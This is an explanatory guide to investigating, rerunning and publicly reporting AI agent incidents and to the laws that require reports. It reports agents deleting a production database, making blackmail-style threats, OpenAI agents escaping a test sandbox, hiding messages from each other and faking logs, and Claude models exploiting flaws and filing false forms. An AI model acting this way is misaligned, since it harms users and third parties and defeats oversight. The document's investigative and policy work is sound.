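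Crane and Railway describe different moments, so both accounts can be true. The database entries also describe different moments. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* mentions the recovery, but OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports "significant data loss" and a "30-hour outage". In Crane's post, the 30 hours refer to his wait for an answer from Railway, and by then his customers were working again from the old backup. An investigator should put a date beside every statement about damage. Even with a full recovery, the incident is still level 3 on the severity scale, because the rental firms lost a day's normal work.

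#### Sorting the causes

The contextual factors have the best support, because Crane and Railway agree on them despite their opposing interests. Both say that the agent found a token and that Railway's system accepted it. Tom's Hardware quotes Railway's admission that deletions through its website could be undone for 48 hours, while deletions through its API took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. PocketOS also contributed by keeping the token where the agent could read it and having no recent backup elsewhere, although Railway had documented that wiping a volume deletes its backups.

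Among the system factors, the obvious one to investigate is Cursor's advertised protection against destructive commands, which did not stop the deletion. Cursor's logs could show whether the protection examined the command and allowed it or never examined it, and without them nobody can tell what needs repair.

The cognitive error was probably in understanding or decision-making. The agent may have mistaken the volume for test data, or it may have had signs that the data was live and deleted it anyway. Action execution looks fine, since the command did what it was written to do. The text that the model produced before the deletion might show which happened, but Crane's post relies on text produced afterwards.

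### Why the agent's confession isn't evidence of the cause

Crane asked the agent why it had made the deletion. The agent answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, hadn't checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane calls this a written confession and puts it "on the record".

The model wrote that answer from the text it was given, which included the rules, the failed task, the deletion and a question from an upset user. Another model given the same text could have written a similar confession without having deleted anything, so the answer can't show what led to the deletion. Live Science adds that AI agents can adopt an apologetic tone to please a user.

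The confession is also doubtful because the rule it quotes, as worded there, didn't forbid the deletion. That rule bans destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code, but the agent deleted the volume with a request to Railway. The deletion may well have gone against the spirit of the rule, and PocketOS may have had other rules that covered it. Still, a company that accepted the confession might never notice the gap in its instructions.

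Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence, because it is part of the text the model uses to generate its next step. But Ezell and colleagues caution that this reasoning doesn't always match the process behind the output. They also cite an experiment in which a model learned to hide its intentions after developers penalised it for writing about cheating.

A confession can still give an investigator things to check. The PocketOS agent wrote that it hadn't read Railway's documentation and that nobody had asked it to delete anything. The investigator can check the first claim against the record of tool calls and the second against the user's messages. The investigator should secure the log before asking the agent anything, and then question only a copy, so that the agent's explanation isn't added to the original record. It is also worthwhile to ask the same neutral question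 twenty times, because if the explanations all differ, none of them deserves much weight.

### What re-running the agent can show

An investigator with the full log can put a copy of the agent back in the same situation. The copy needs the same model version, system prompt, settings and memory, with simulated tools that can't reach anyone. The investigator can give the model the saved text up to the moment before the threat, without rerunning the earlier work, and generate the next output 100 times.

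Even if none of the 100 outputs contains a threat, the agent could still be dangerous. If the true rate of threats is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 100 runs, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3%, so a rate of up to about 3% is compatible with this result. The upper limit is approximately 3/*n*.

Much lower rates matter when many people use an agent. At a rate of one threat in 10,000 runs, a developer whose customers do a million runs should expect about 100 threats, and the wholesaler should expect five in its 50,000 runs a year. With 100 reruns, the investigator would have only a 1% chance of seeing at least one threat, and would need about 30,000 reruns for a 95% chance.

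Comparisons need far fewer runs. Suppose the threat appears in 30 of 100 outputs when the text includes a certain email from the café owner, and in none of 100 when the investigator removes it. The email almost certainly makes the threat more likely, but it may be only an angry complaint rather than an injection. The investigator still has to read it to see whether it contains instructions for the agent.

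Some incidents can't be recreated, for example because the developer has withdrawn the model version or the customer database has changed. Pustozerova and colleagues note that agents combine tools, data and other agents as they run, so the conditions behind an incident may never have existed during testing. A model may also behave differently if it detects that the reconstruction is a test. For serious cases, Ezell and colleagues want developers to give investigators secure access to the original model and software.

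A successful rerun shows that this set-up can produce the threat, but a clerk might still have typed the original. Only the records of the original run can rule that out.

### Four possible findings

The investigator should reach a separate finding for each harmful action:

| Finding | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Instructed | The words that asked for the action, and a record of which user or deployer wrote them |
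| Injected | The outside text that asked for it, and a log that shows the agent received this text before it acted |
| Uninstructed | Every text the model received, including memory and messages from other agents, with no request for the action, and records that rule out a person using the agent's account |
| Undetermined | A gap in the records that could hide an instruction, or evidence that points both ways |

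A finding of "uninstructed" requires the most complete records because it claims that there was no instruction. If the wholesaler has lost the incoming mail for that morning, it can't rule out an injection, even if the rest of the log shows no sign of one. The finding should then be "undetermined", with a note of what is missing.

A finding on whether the agent was instructed to act as it did rarely shows what to repair, so the report should also list the contributing factors. For the café owner's email, it might read: "The agent took the landlord's name from the billing contacts and threatened to write to him. The threat was uninstructed, since no text the agent received contained a request for it. The mail tool had no check on threats."

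The deletion at PocketOS is established, because the customer and the host both confirm it. The claim that nobody instructed it is only plausible, because it rests on Crane's account and an agent's confession. Nothing suggests that anyone did, but an investigator would need the user's messages and the full log to raise the grade.

### When the agent may run again

Practice 7 covers restarting the agent. According to National Law Review's summary, the organisation should rebuild the agent from versions it has verified, fix the weaknesses that the agent exploited and check that the monitors, logs, permission limits and shutdown controls work. It should also confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it. Verification is needed because an agent may have changed its own files or memory. If the wholesaler restarts its agent with the note about landlords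 still in memory, the threats may start again.

Replaying an incident against a fixed rule is more informative than replaying it against the model alone. Even if 100 reruns of the model are harmless, its threat rate could still be 3%, but a mail tool that holds every message mentioning a landlord will hold the original email every time. The wholesaler should also test reworded versions of the email, because the next threat might mention "the owner of your building" instead.

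The repair depends on what the investigation finds. If the agent was instructed to make the threat, the wholesaler has to correct the system prompt or deal with the person who gave the order. If the cause was an injection, it has to remove the malicious text from the mailbox and the agent's memory. If the agent made the threat without instruction, the wholesaler needs to tighten the limits on what it can send, and possibly change the model. If the cause is undetermined, the wholesaler should restart the agent only with a safeguard that works for any cause, such as a person who reads every outgoing message.

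If the incident happened during training, the agencies advise developers to recover without reinforcing the behaviour or making it harder to detect. Simply penalising the model could make detection harder, as the experiment with hidden reasoning suggests.

Someone with authority should sign the decision to restart the agent and state the remaining risk. At the wholesaler, the manager might write that the agent can resume routine reminders, that the clerk will approve each of the next 300 messages, and that once those approvals end, the agent could still send a threat in words the mail tool doesn't recognise. The manager should also move the café owner's account from the agent to a person.

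## What an incident report should contain and how soon it should be published

When the wholesaler restarts its agent, it has a log, a finding and a repair. Other businesses that rent the same agent have none of these, and telling them that "our AI went rogue" would be too vague to help. The wholesaler needs to describe the event in a form that outsiders can check and compare with other cases. Businesses still have no agreed form for this, though ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop wanted common formats.

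### The fields of a good report

Sidhu and colleagues have drafted a template for incident reports. The reporter sends the completed form to an outside body, which gives the incident a number so that later reports can refer to it. Each report is marked as initial, follow-up or final, and the reporter can label dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. The description covers only what the system did or failed to do, and suspected causes go elsewhere on the form. The template also has boxes for psychological harm and for people who were affected without being users, so it would have a place for the café owner's sleepless week, although that might not count under the OECD's definition.

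The form requires the model's name and version and has no "unknown" box, so the café owner could never complete it, even though Sidhu and colleagues want first reports to require only what people can reasonably provide. Every field should accept "unknown". A public report also needs the label "withheld", with a reason, because a blank could mean either that nobody knows or that someone would rather not say.

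The table below simplifies their template and adds fields for detection, severity, instructions, evidence and notifications.

| Field | What to enter | Question it helps to answer later |
|---|---|---|
| Stage and number | Initial, follow-up or final, and the incident's number | Which version is current? |
| Reporter | Name, contact details, and role as developer, deployer, user or outsider | Did this person see the event, and who can explain it? |
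| Dates | When the event began, when someone noticed it, when the harm stopped and when the agent returned to normal use | How long did it go unnoticed, and which logs matter? |
| Detection | A monitor, a complaint or chance | Which safeguard worked? |
| Behaviour | Exact words and actions, without explanation | Was it a threat, coercion, erratic behaviour or an error? |
| Agent | Model and version, supplier, tools, permissions and approval rules | Could another business's agent do the same? |
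| Task | What the agent was for, and what it was doing at the time | Was the action in scope? |
| People affected | How many users and outsiders, and how it affected them | Who still needs help or a warning? |
| Severity | Actual level, and potential level for a near-miss or test | How urgent is the response? |
| Instructions | The deployer or a user, an attacker, nobody or unknown, with the evidence | Was it a control incident? |
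| Suspected factors | Problems with data, the model, the software, its use or its management | What needs repair? |
| Evidence | What someone saved, when, and who holds it | Can an investigator check the report? |
| Notifications and changes | Who has heard, when, and what the deployer has altered | Is anyone still at risk? |

The detection field is worth adding because automated monitors miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

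An incident report should give separate dates for when someone fixed the system and when the harm stopped. The "end date" in the European Commission's draft form could mean either. Sidhu and colleagues use the return to normal functioning, which can be misleading for a threat, because the wholesaler might repair its agent in an afternoon while the person the agent threatened worries for a month.

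### A worked example

Suppose the wholesaler has a second agent, which checks staff expenses. On Tuesday 3 November it asks a delivery driver for a missing fuel receipt. He replies that he has lost it and tells the agent to drop the matter. The agent says it will tell the other drivers about the pay advance he asked for in March unless he sends the receipt by five o'clock. He rings the manager, who pauses the agent.

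By Friday, the wholesaler could publish this initial report, if the driver agrees:

| Field | Entry in the public version | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Stage and number | Initial report, no number yet | Known |
| Reporter | The deployer, a small business | Name withheld to protect the employee |
| Dates: threat and detection | 3 November, 14:06 and 14:20 | Known |
| Dates: end of harm and return to use | The agent is still paused | Unknown |
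| Detection | The employee rang the manager, and no monitor raised an alarm | Known |
| Behaviour | The agent told an employee that it would reveal private information to colleagues unless he sent a document that day | Known |
| Exact words | They contain the private information | Withheld |
| Agent: set-up | A ready-made expenses agent that could read payroll records and email staff without approval | Known |
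| Agent: model version | The deployer has asked the supplier | Unknown |
| Task | Chasing missing receipts | Known |
| People affected: this message | One employee | Known |
| People affected: other messages | The search of sent mail will finish on 10 November | Unknown |
| Effect on his health | Personal | Withheld |
| Severity | Level 3, since the agent could have carried out the threat | Known |
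| Instructions | None in the system prompt or the employee's messages, but nobody has yet checked the agent's memory | Unknown |
| Suspected factor | Access to payroll records that the task didn't require | Unknown whether it was decisive |
| Evidence | The deployer copied the log, system prompt and sent mail on 3 November | Contents withheld |
| Notifications and changes | The manager spoke to the employee and told the supplier on 3 November, and has since removed the agent's access to payroll | Known |

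The report doesn't establish the cause, but another business with a similar agent could already use it to check whether the agent has access to payroll records and remove that access the same day. The software firm should receive a fuller version with the run number and, if the driver agrees, the exact words.

The public version calls him "an employee" because a wholesaler may have only four drivers. Removing his name would do little to hide him from colleagues if the report still gave his job and employer. Sidhu and colleagues also point to research in which attackers recovered personal information from pseudonymised data, where codes had replaced names.

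### Whom to tell, and in what order

The last three practices that NIST, NSA and CISA recommend are to coordinate with affected parties, notify government and share information publicly. According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies ask organisations to meet their legal reporting duties and then voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA about control incidents and near-misses. They want organisations to publish details "as early as feasible", where appropriate.

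For a deployer, that suggests the following order. If anyone is in danger, the police come before everyone on the list.

1. **The person affected**, as soon as the deployer knows. The driver shouldn't learn from a database that his employer has published his case, and he should see the draft and be able to correct it.
2. **The software firm and the developer**, on the same day. They may soon delete their records, and their other customers may have the same problem. Participants in the NIST workshop saw a need for stronger contract terms on such notifications. The wholesaler's contract should oblige the software firm to pass a report on to the developer, and to pass back any warning from other customers.
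3. **Other people at risk**, once the deployer has searched the agent's messages. They include anyone who received a similar threat and, through the traders' association, businesses with the same product.
4. **Government bodies that accept voluntary reports.** For NIST and the NSA, an expenses agent is a marginal case, because their practices are mainly about more capable agents.
5. **Public databases.** The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, as does the AIAAIC Repository, another public collection. The OECD's monitor will probably miss an incident that no journalist has written about.

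A deployer should be careful about contacting people whom a threat mentions. If the wholesaler warned the café owner's landlord about the email, it would reveal her debt and so carry out the agent's threat. The wholesaler should contact him only if the agent has already written to him or he is at risk himself, and should preferably ask her first.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

OpenAI's framework of 16 September 2026 followed a dispute over an event the company had not treated as a security incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the "wiki incident" for weeks. Reuters reported that they kept it hidden while they dealt with the aftermath of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A spokesperson said OpenAI's legal team had not discouraged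 an investigation.

OpenAI had handled the Hugging Face attack under its usual security procedures because the attack affected another company. The wiki incident looked to OpenAI like a research finding, so a rule that required harm could have left it out. Under the new framework, an event can qualify without any harm. This is a good choice because an agent's conduct may reveal a danger before anyone gets hurt, which is also why near-misses are worth recording.

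The framework lets staff flag events, sorts them into three tracks and sets targets of six and twelve business days, or about eight and sixteen calendar days. OpenAI has published six initial reports. Readers can't tell whether the company met the targets unless each report gives the date of detection. OpenAI also decides for itself which events qualify.

Before it published the framework, OpenAI said that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developer intended. The Next Web objects that OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets reporting deadlines. The objection is fair for serious breaches and serious harm, but weaker for events that hurt nobody, which are the ones for which OpenAI most needed a rule.

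A small deployer doesn't need three tracks, but it can copy the practice of letting staff flag odd behaviour. The clerk may notice an odd message without knowing whether it counts as an incident. She should be able to send it to the manager with one sentence of explanation, and the manager can decide later how to classify it.

### Anthropic's October disclosure

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published an account of unintended actions by Claude models in tests and internal use, in four categories: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around a token or fee to reach data, and using link-shortening services to escape limits on a tool that fetches web pages.

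Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several cases. Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the code and used it to run its calculations on the university's server. Mythos 5 took working access tokens from a settings file for a local government's property map, then queried the map's server directly for data that normally costs money. An unreleased research model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it.

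Anthropic's models also submitted visa applications through a public form on the US State Department's website. A department spokesman quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* said there were 20 applications and that the department didn't process them because they were incomplete. The research model's form may have been one of these applications, but Anthropic did not name the agencies in its account.

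Anthropic says it left out the names to avoid exposing weaknesses in the organisations' systems, and because the organisations asked it to. It gave less detail about each case for the same reason. It had notified every agency involved and briefed the White House. Some of the missing information still came out when the State Department supplied its number and the Philadelphia police published their own statement about the false homicide tip. A company that withholds a name should expect the affected party to disclose it, and should ask beforehand what that party plans to publish.

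The parties also disagreed about how bad the events were. Anthropic wrote that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed in July and September. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new unit that oversees AI, called them "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government and other systems. The police said their safeguards had limited the effect of the tip but didn't make it less serious. These statements can all be accurate, since a visa form that nobody processes does little damage but is still a false application to a government. A report should therefore list what happened to each party, so that readers can check a conclusion like "minimal", and let each party describe the effect in its own words.

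The police also called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic published its account nine business days after it discovered the tip, which would have missed a six-day target but met a twelve-day one. Nearly all of the delay came before Anthropic discovered the tip, and a publication target doesn't shorten that period.

### How companies report incidents now

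The best available figures on ordinary practice come from Manifold Security, a vendor with a commercial interest in making agents look poorly controlled. Its ledger covers 59 incidents, and the median time to disclosure was 70 days. About seven of the disclosures (12%) named the exact model, and about 14 (24%) gave the full root cause.

The 70-day median covers only disclosed incidents, so the ledger shows how long companies take when they do disclose something. If more than 59 other incidents remain undisclosed, over half of all incidents have no disclosure date, and the median for the whole group is undefined.

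The other two figures have different explanations. A business that rents an agent can usually find out which model it runs on by asking the supplier, so a missing name often means someone didn't ask or chose not to say. Root causes are much harder to find, and a deployer may not know why its agent threatened someone. The 76% of cases without a full root cause must include some where the cause is unknown and others where it was withheld, but readers can't tell which is which unless reports label each gap as unknown or withheld.

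### Early or complete

Anthropic's disclosures in the summer show that an early report can get the main facts out quickly but be incomplete. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it began to review past transcripts, and disclosed the first three break-ins a week later. In September it added the fourth and a fuller explanation of the models' conduct. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes the fourth break-in, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke the machine it was meant to attack. The model tried to leave the task eight times, couldn't, and then attacked a stranger's machine.

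That detail is useful to anyone who designs an agent, because it suggests giving the agent a way to give up. Anthropic published it about six weeks after the early report. If Anthropic had waited for the complete account before publishing anything, other developers would have spent those six weeks unaware that a supposedly isolated test might be connected to the internet. The early report was incomplete about the number of break-ins and their causes, but developers could still act on it.

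The drawback of early reports is that people repeat the first version and miss the correction, as happened with the data loss at PocketOS. A cause announced too early is especially hard to take back. If the wholesaler announces that its supplier's model threatens people and then finds that an injected email prompted the threats, the supplier may lose customers over a fault it didn't have.

The best compromise is to publish different fields at different times. Within about twelve business days of detection, a deployer can usually describe the behaviour, the agent's permissions and the safeguard that failed. The cause can stay "unknown" until the investigation ends. Each later version should keep the same report number and state what has changed, so that readers can tell that an older version is out of date.

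A delay can also be measured by the number of people threatened before the warning is published. Suppose the software firm has 2,000 customers and its expenses agent threatens one employee across all of them each week. If the firm publishes a warning after 70 days, ten people will already have received threats, compared with two or three if it publishes after 16. The delay matters most when the repair is simple, such as removing access to payroll, because customers can make it as soon as they hear about the problem.

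### What a report may reasonably withhold

Some details would help an attacker more than they would help another deployer. If Anthropic had named the university while the flaw in its server was still open, anyone could have looked for the flaw. The same applies to the exact text of a prompt injection that still works. It would be reasonable to withhold such details until someone has fixed the weakness, but the report should give a date on which its author will review that decision, because the details could otherwise be withheld indefinitely "for security reasons".

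A threat the agent made without being instructed to usually contains less for an attacker to copy. The private information in it and the identity of the person who received it still need protection. The driver's pay advance, for example, never needs to become public. If the driver objects even to a summary, the wholesaler can still report the threat privately to the software firm, which can later publish a count of threats across all its customers.

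Companies also keep quiet to protect themselves. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, told SC Media that a victim's criminal complaint could oblige prosecutors to investigate an AI company whose agents had attacked the victim. A deployer worried about this should take legal advice about the wording of its report, but it should warn the person affected without waiting for that advice, because the driver has to decide by five o'clock whether to give in.

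Employees may also withhold information. Sidhu and colleagues' template requires the reporter's name, which helps the receiving body check the report but may deter an engineer who fears for her job. Carnegie Mellon University's presentation *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) proposes a channel that removes identifying details, so that engineers and whistleblowers can describe failures without fear of reprisal. It also proposes a compulsory repository under federal oversight, with first-hand reports that can be investigated. The two ideas work best together if the repository's staff know the reporter's identity but the public doesn't, since a wholly anonymous report would leave a caseworker with no one to question.

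An outside investigator can reduce the conflict between openness and security in a similar way. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate the four break-ins independently. If METR sees the names and full transcripts, it can tell the public whether Anthropic's account is fair without publishing details that would help an attacker. A small business can't commission such an inquiry for every hostile email, but the wholesaler could, with the driver's permission, let someone from the traders' association read his messages and confirm in the public report that the summary matches them.

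## Legal duties to report

The wholesaler could choose whom to tell about its expenses agent's threat to the driver only if no law specified who must be told. If the wholesaler did business in the European Union, California, New York and Australia, would anyone have to report the threat, and if so, to whom and by when?

In late 2026, AI laws would probably not require anyone to report erratic or threatening behaviour by an AI agent at work. These laws mainly bind the companies that train the largest models, and the American laws apply almost entirely to disasters. Older laws on personal data and workplace safety are more likely to affect the wholesaler.

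| Rules | Who must report | To whom, and by when | Does the threat to the driver count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 at the earliest) | The system's provider, and in part the deployer | National authorities, within 2, 10 or 15 days | Possibly |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | The developer | The EU's AI Office, without undue delay | Possibly |
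| California's SB 53 | The developer of a frontier model | The state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or another suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are at risk | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer of a frontier model | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | No |
| Australia's plans | "Frontier AI" companies | The Australian government, "rapidly" | Nobody knows yet |

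### The European Union

The AI Act requires reports of a "serious incident". Sidhu and colleagues quote the definition, under which an incident or malfunction of an AI system must directly or indirectly lead to one of four results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
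- serious harm to property or the environment

Near-misses don't count as reportable incidents. The threat didn't harm the driver's health or cost him money, so it could qualify only as an infringement of fundamental rights. The wording of that category sets no minimum level of harm. Data protection is a fundamental right in EU law, and an agent that uses a driver's payroll record to pressure him has probably broken the rules that protect that right. A lawyer could therefore argue that the message was a reportable incident as soon as the agent sent it. An authority might still decide that lawmakers didn't intend the category to cover one email about a fuel receipt.

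For high-risk systems, the duty to report falls on the provider, here the software firm that sold the agent. It would have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for anything else. The wholesaler would also have to inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities.

But the expenses agent may not be high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour of staff. An agent that only matches receipts to claims probably isn't covered, but one that also scores drivers for honesty could be. The duties for high-risk systems also haven't started yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, and according to the National Law Review they now begin on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

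Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must already report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), published by the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank. A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies, lists them as two to 15 days for the initial report, updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

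If the threat to the driver counted, the company that trained the agent's model might have to report it. But the wholesaler and the software firm may be the only ones who know about it.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 binds "frontier developers", which are companies that have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 calculations to train a single model. A wholesaler that rents an agent isn't one. The full text, in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), requires these developers to report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

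- someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury
- harm results from a "catastrophic risk" that has become real
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

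A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

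Extortion is on that list, so lawmakers did consider agents that blackmail people. The threat to the driver is too small to qualify. If each victim of a blackmailing agent paid $5,000, a single incident would need more than 200,000 victims to pass the $1 billion mark. The deception category doesn't require any victims, but the expenses agent made its threat openly and didn't deceive its developer. The threat might become reportable if a threatened employee were physically harmed. A court would then have to decide whether the threat was a "loss of control", which the law doesn't define.

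Failing to report can cost a developer up to $1 million per violation, but only if the company and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty but don't face this penalty. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

The driver could make a report himself. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a confidential portal open to developers and the public. The office must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public, so he could reasonably expect no reply.

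The original version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act had a broader definition, covering events that suggested a model could cause "critical harm". Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* lists the examples, which included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". The expenses agent fits that description, but critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final version uses California's definition. The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Fischer and Presta add that Illinois has a similar law with the same start date and 72-hour deadline.

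New York's 72-hour reporting deadline may be less strict than it sounds. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes a memo in which the governor counts the 72 hours from when the developer has determined that a critical safety incident occurred. California's 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of the incident. If New York's regulator follows the memo, a company that spends a month deciding whether an event qualifies could still report on time.

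The New York law won't help the driver much either. It doesn't regulate deployers as a separate class, as JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* points out, so the wholesaler has no duty under it. The driver also couldn't sue a developer for breaking it, because it gives individuals no right of action, according to IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site, reports that they had used a software flaw to reach the internet, apparently to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents left each other secret messages on a message board and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the board, and 700 joined the attack.

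On 10 August, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services told lawmakers that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. This is easy to accept for three of the four categories, because nobody died or was injured, nobody stole a model's weights, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

The deception category is less clear. The faked logs look like an attempt to subvert the developer's monitoring. The law's exclusion for evaluations applies only to deception, and only in a test designed to elicit it, so it is narrower than Mission Local's description of the law as covering incidents "outside of an evaluation". OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking skills, not deception. The case therefore depends on whether the faked logs showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the official's quoted remark gives no detail on that.

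OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, but it is unclear whether it had to. Fischer and Presta note that the attack arguably led to none of the four results listed in the AI Act, though the European Commission's non-binding guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents. The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

So one event fell below California's threshold but still led to an official inquiry in Europe, partly because the company chose to notify and partly because a regulator was willing to ask for more. The different outcomes don't show that the European definition is much wider.

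Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. That bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits of the leading developers and a way to shut their models down. As the bill's author and a candidate for Congress at the time of his comment, Wiener had reasons to defend it. But Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the state assembly, also told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. With a threshold this high, a regulator that receives no reports can't tell whether companies are obeying the law.

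### The Medicare portal and Australia's plans

In the second event, in June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The agent was researching public medical spending, not taking a test of hacking skills. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) describes it as a prototype that bypassed its safeguards and reached a section with private files. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays a report in The Guardian, says the agent also got into three other systems.

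OpenAI learned of the breach in August but didn't tell the Australian government until mid-September, when it emailed a general inbox that staff checked once a day. The delay of about a month was twice what California allows for qualifying incidents, though this one wouldn't have qualified because it injured nobody and did little damage. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

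Australia had no rule requiring faster notification. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that notification was at their discretion and that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents.

On 10 November 2026, the government announced that it would write a law. Companies would have to notify the government of incidents "rapidly", allow independent evaluation of their models, manage serious risks, maintain security controls, publish their safety frameworks and adapt to new standards. A new regulator could impose "significant penalties". The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare breach, including one to consider making it compulsory to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents that involve agents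 within set time limits.

These plans are not yet law, and the government intends to introduce a bill in 2027. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman, notes that the announcement gives no start date and no threshold for which companies or models it will cover.

"Misaligned behaviour" could be a much wider category than California's. A threat that nobody asked an agent to make would probably fit, even if it did no harm. But the duty would fall on "frontier AI" companies, so an Australian wholesaler would not have to report anything unless the bill goes further than the announcement.

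### The White House's demand for immediate disclosure

After Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that its models had submitted visa applications and a false police tip, the White House's Super Intelligence Force declared that AI developers must disclose such incidents immediately and repair the harm. According to *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, a report by the Polish broadcaster RMF24, the group said this duty isn't optional and warned that the administration won't tolerate late reports, but its statement specified no penalty.

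The demand has political weight but doesn't seem to create a legal duty. Fischer and Presta find no federal law that clearly requires companies to report such events. The Force is a task force that the president set up on 4 October to coordinate policy and make recommendations within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. Eight days after the demand, the Force's head, Jay Clayton, cited the visa applications as a reason it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). This suggests that companies don't already have a duty to report.

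The accord that six technology companies signed in September doesn't supply the missing legal authority to require reports. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* describes its standards as voluntary, and the president called them "morally binding". The incident practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are also voluntary.

A developer would still be unwise to ignore the demand, since the same government buys its products and may soon regulate it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is designing a process for companies to report incidents to federal officials. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a bill in Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act, that would require incident reports and independent audits and would override state law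 in three areas. None of this is aimed at companies that only use AI agents, such as a wholesaler whose agent has threatened a driver.

### Older duties that may reach the deployer

A deployer that no AI law covers may still have to report what its agent did with personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its British counterpart define a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to personal data being lost, altered, or disclosed or accessed without authorisation. The organisation responsible for the data must tell the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people affected without undue delay.

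The expenses agent threatened to disclose the driver's pay advance but, as far as the wholesaler knew on Friday 6 November, hadn't done so. It had used permissions the wholesaler gave it to read payroll records that its task didn't require. Whether that counts as unauthorised access is debatable. If it does, and the wholesaler knew of it when the driver rang at 14:20 on Tuesday, the 72 hours would end at 14:20 on Friday. The wholesaler should take advice before then, and write down its reasons if it decides not to notify.

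The case would be much simpler if the agent had carried out its threat. A message to the other drivers would be an unauthorised disclosure, and the wholesaler would probably have to report it. If the search of sent mail revealed such a message on 10 November, the wholesaler would have until 13 November to tell the regulator.

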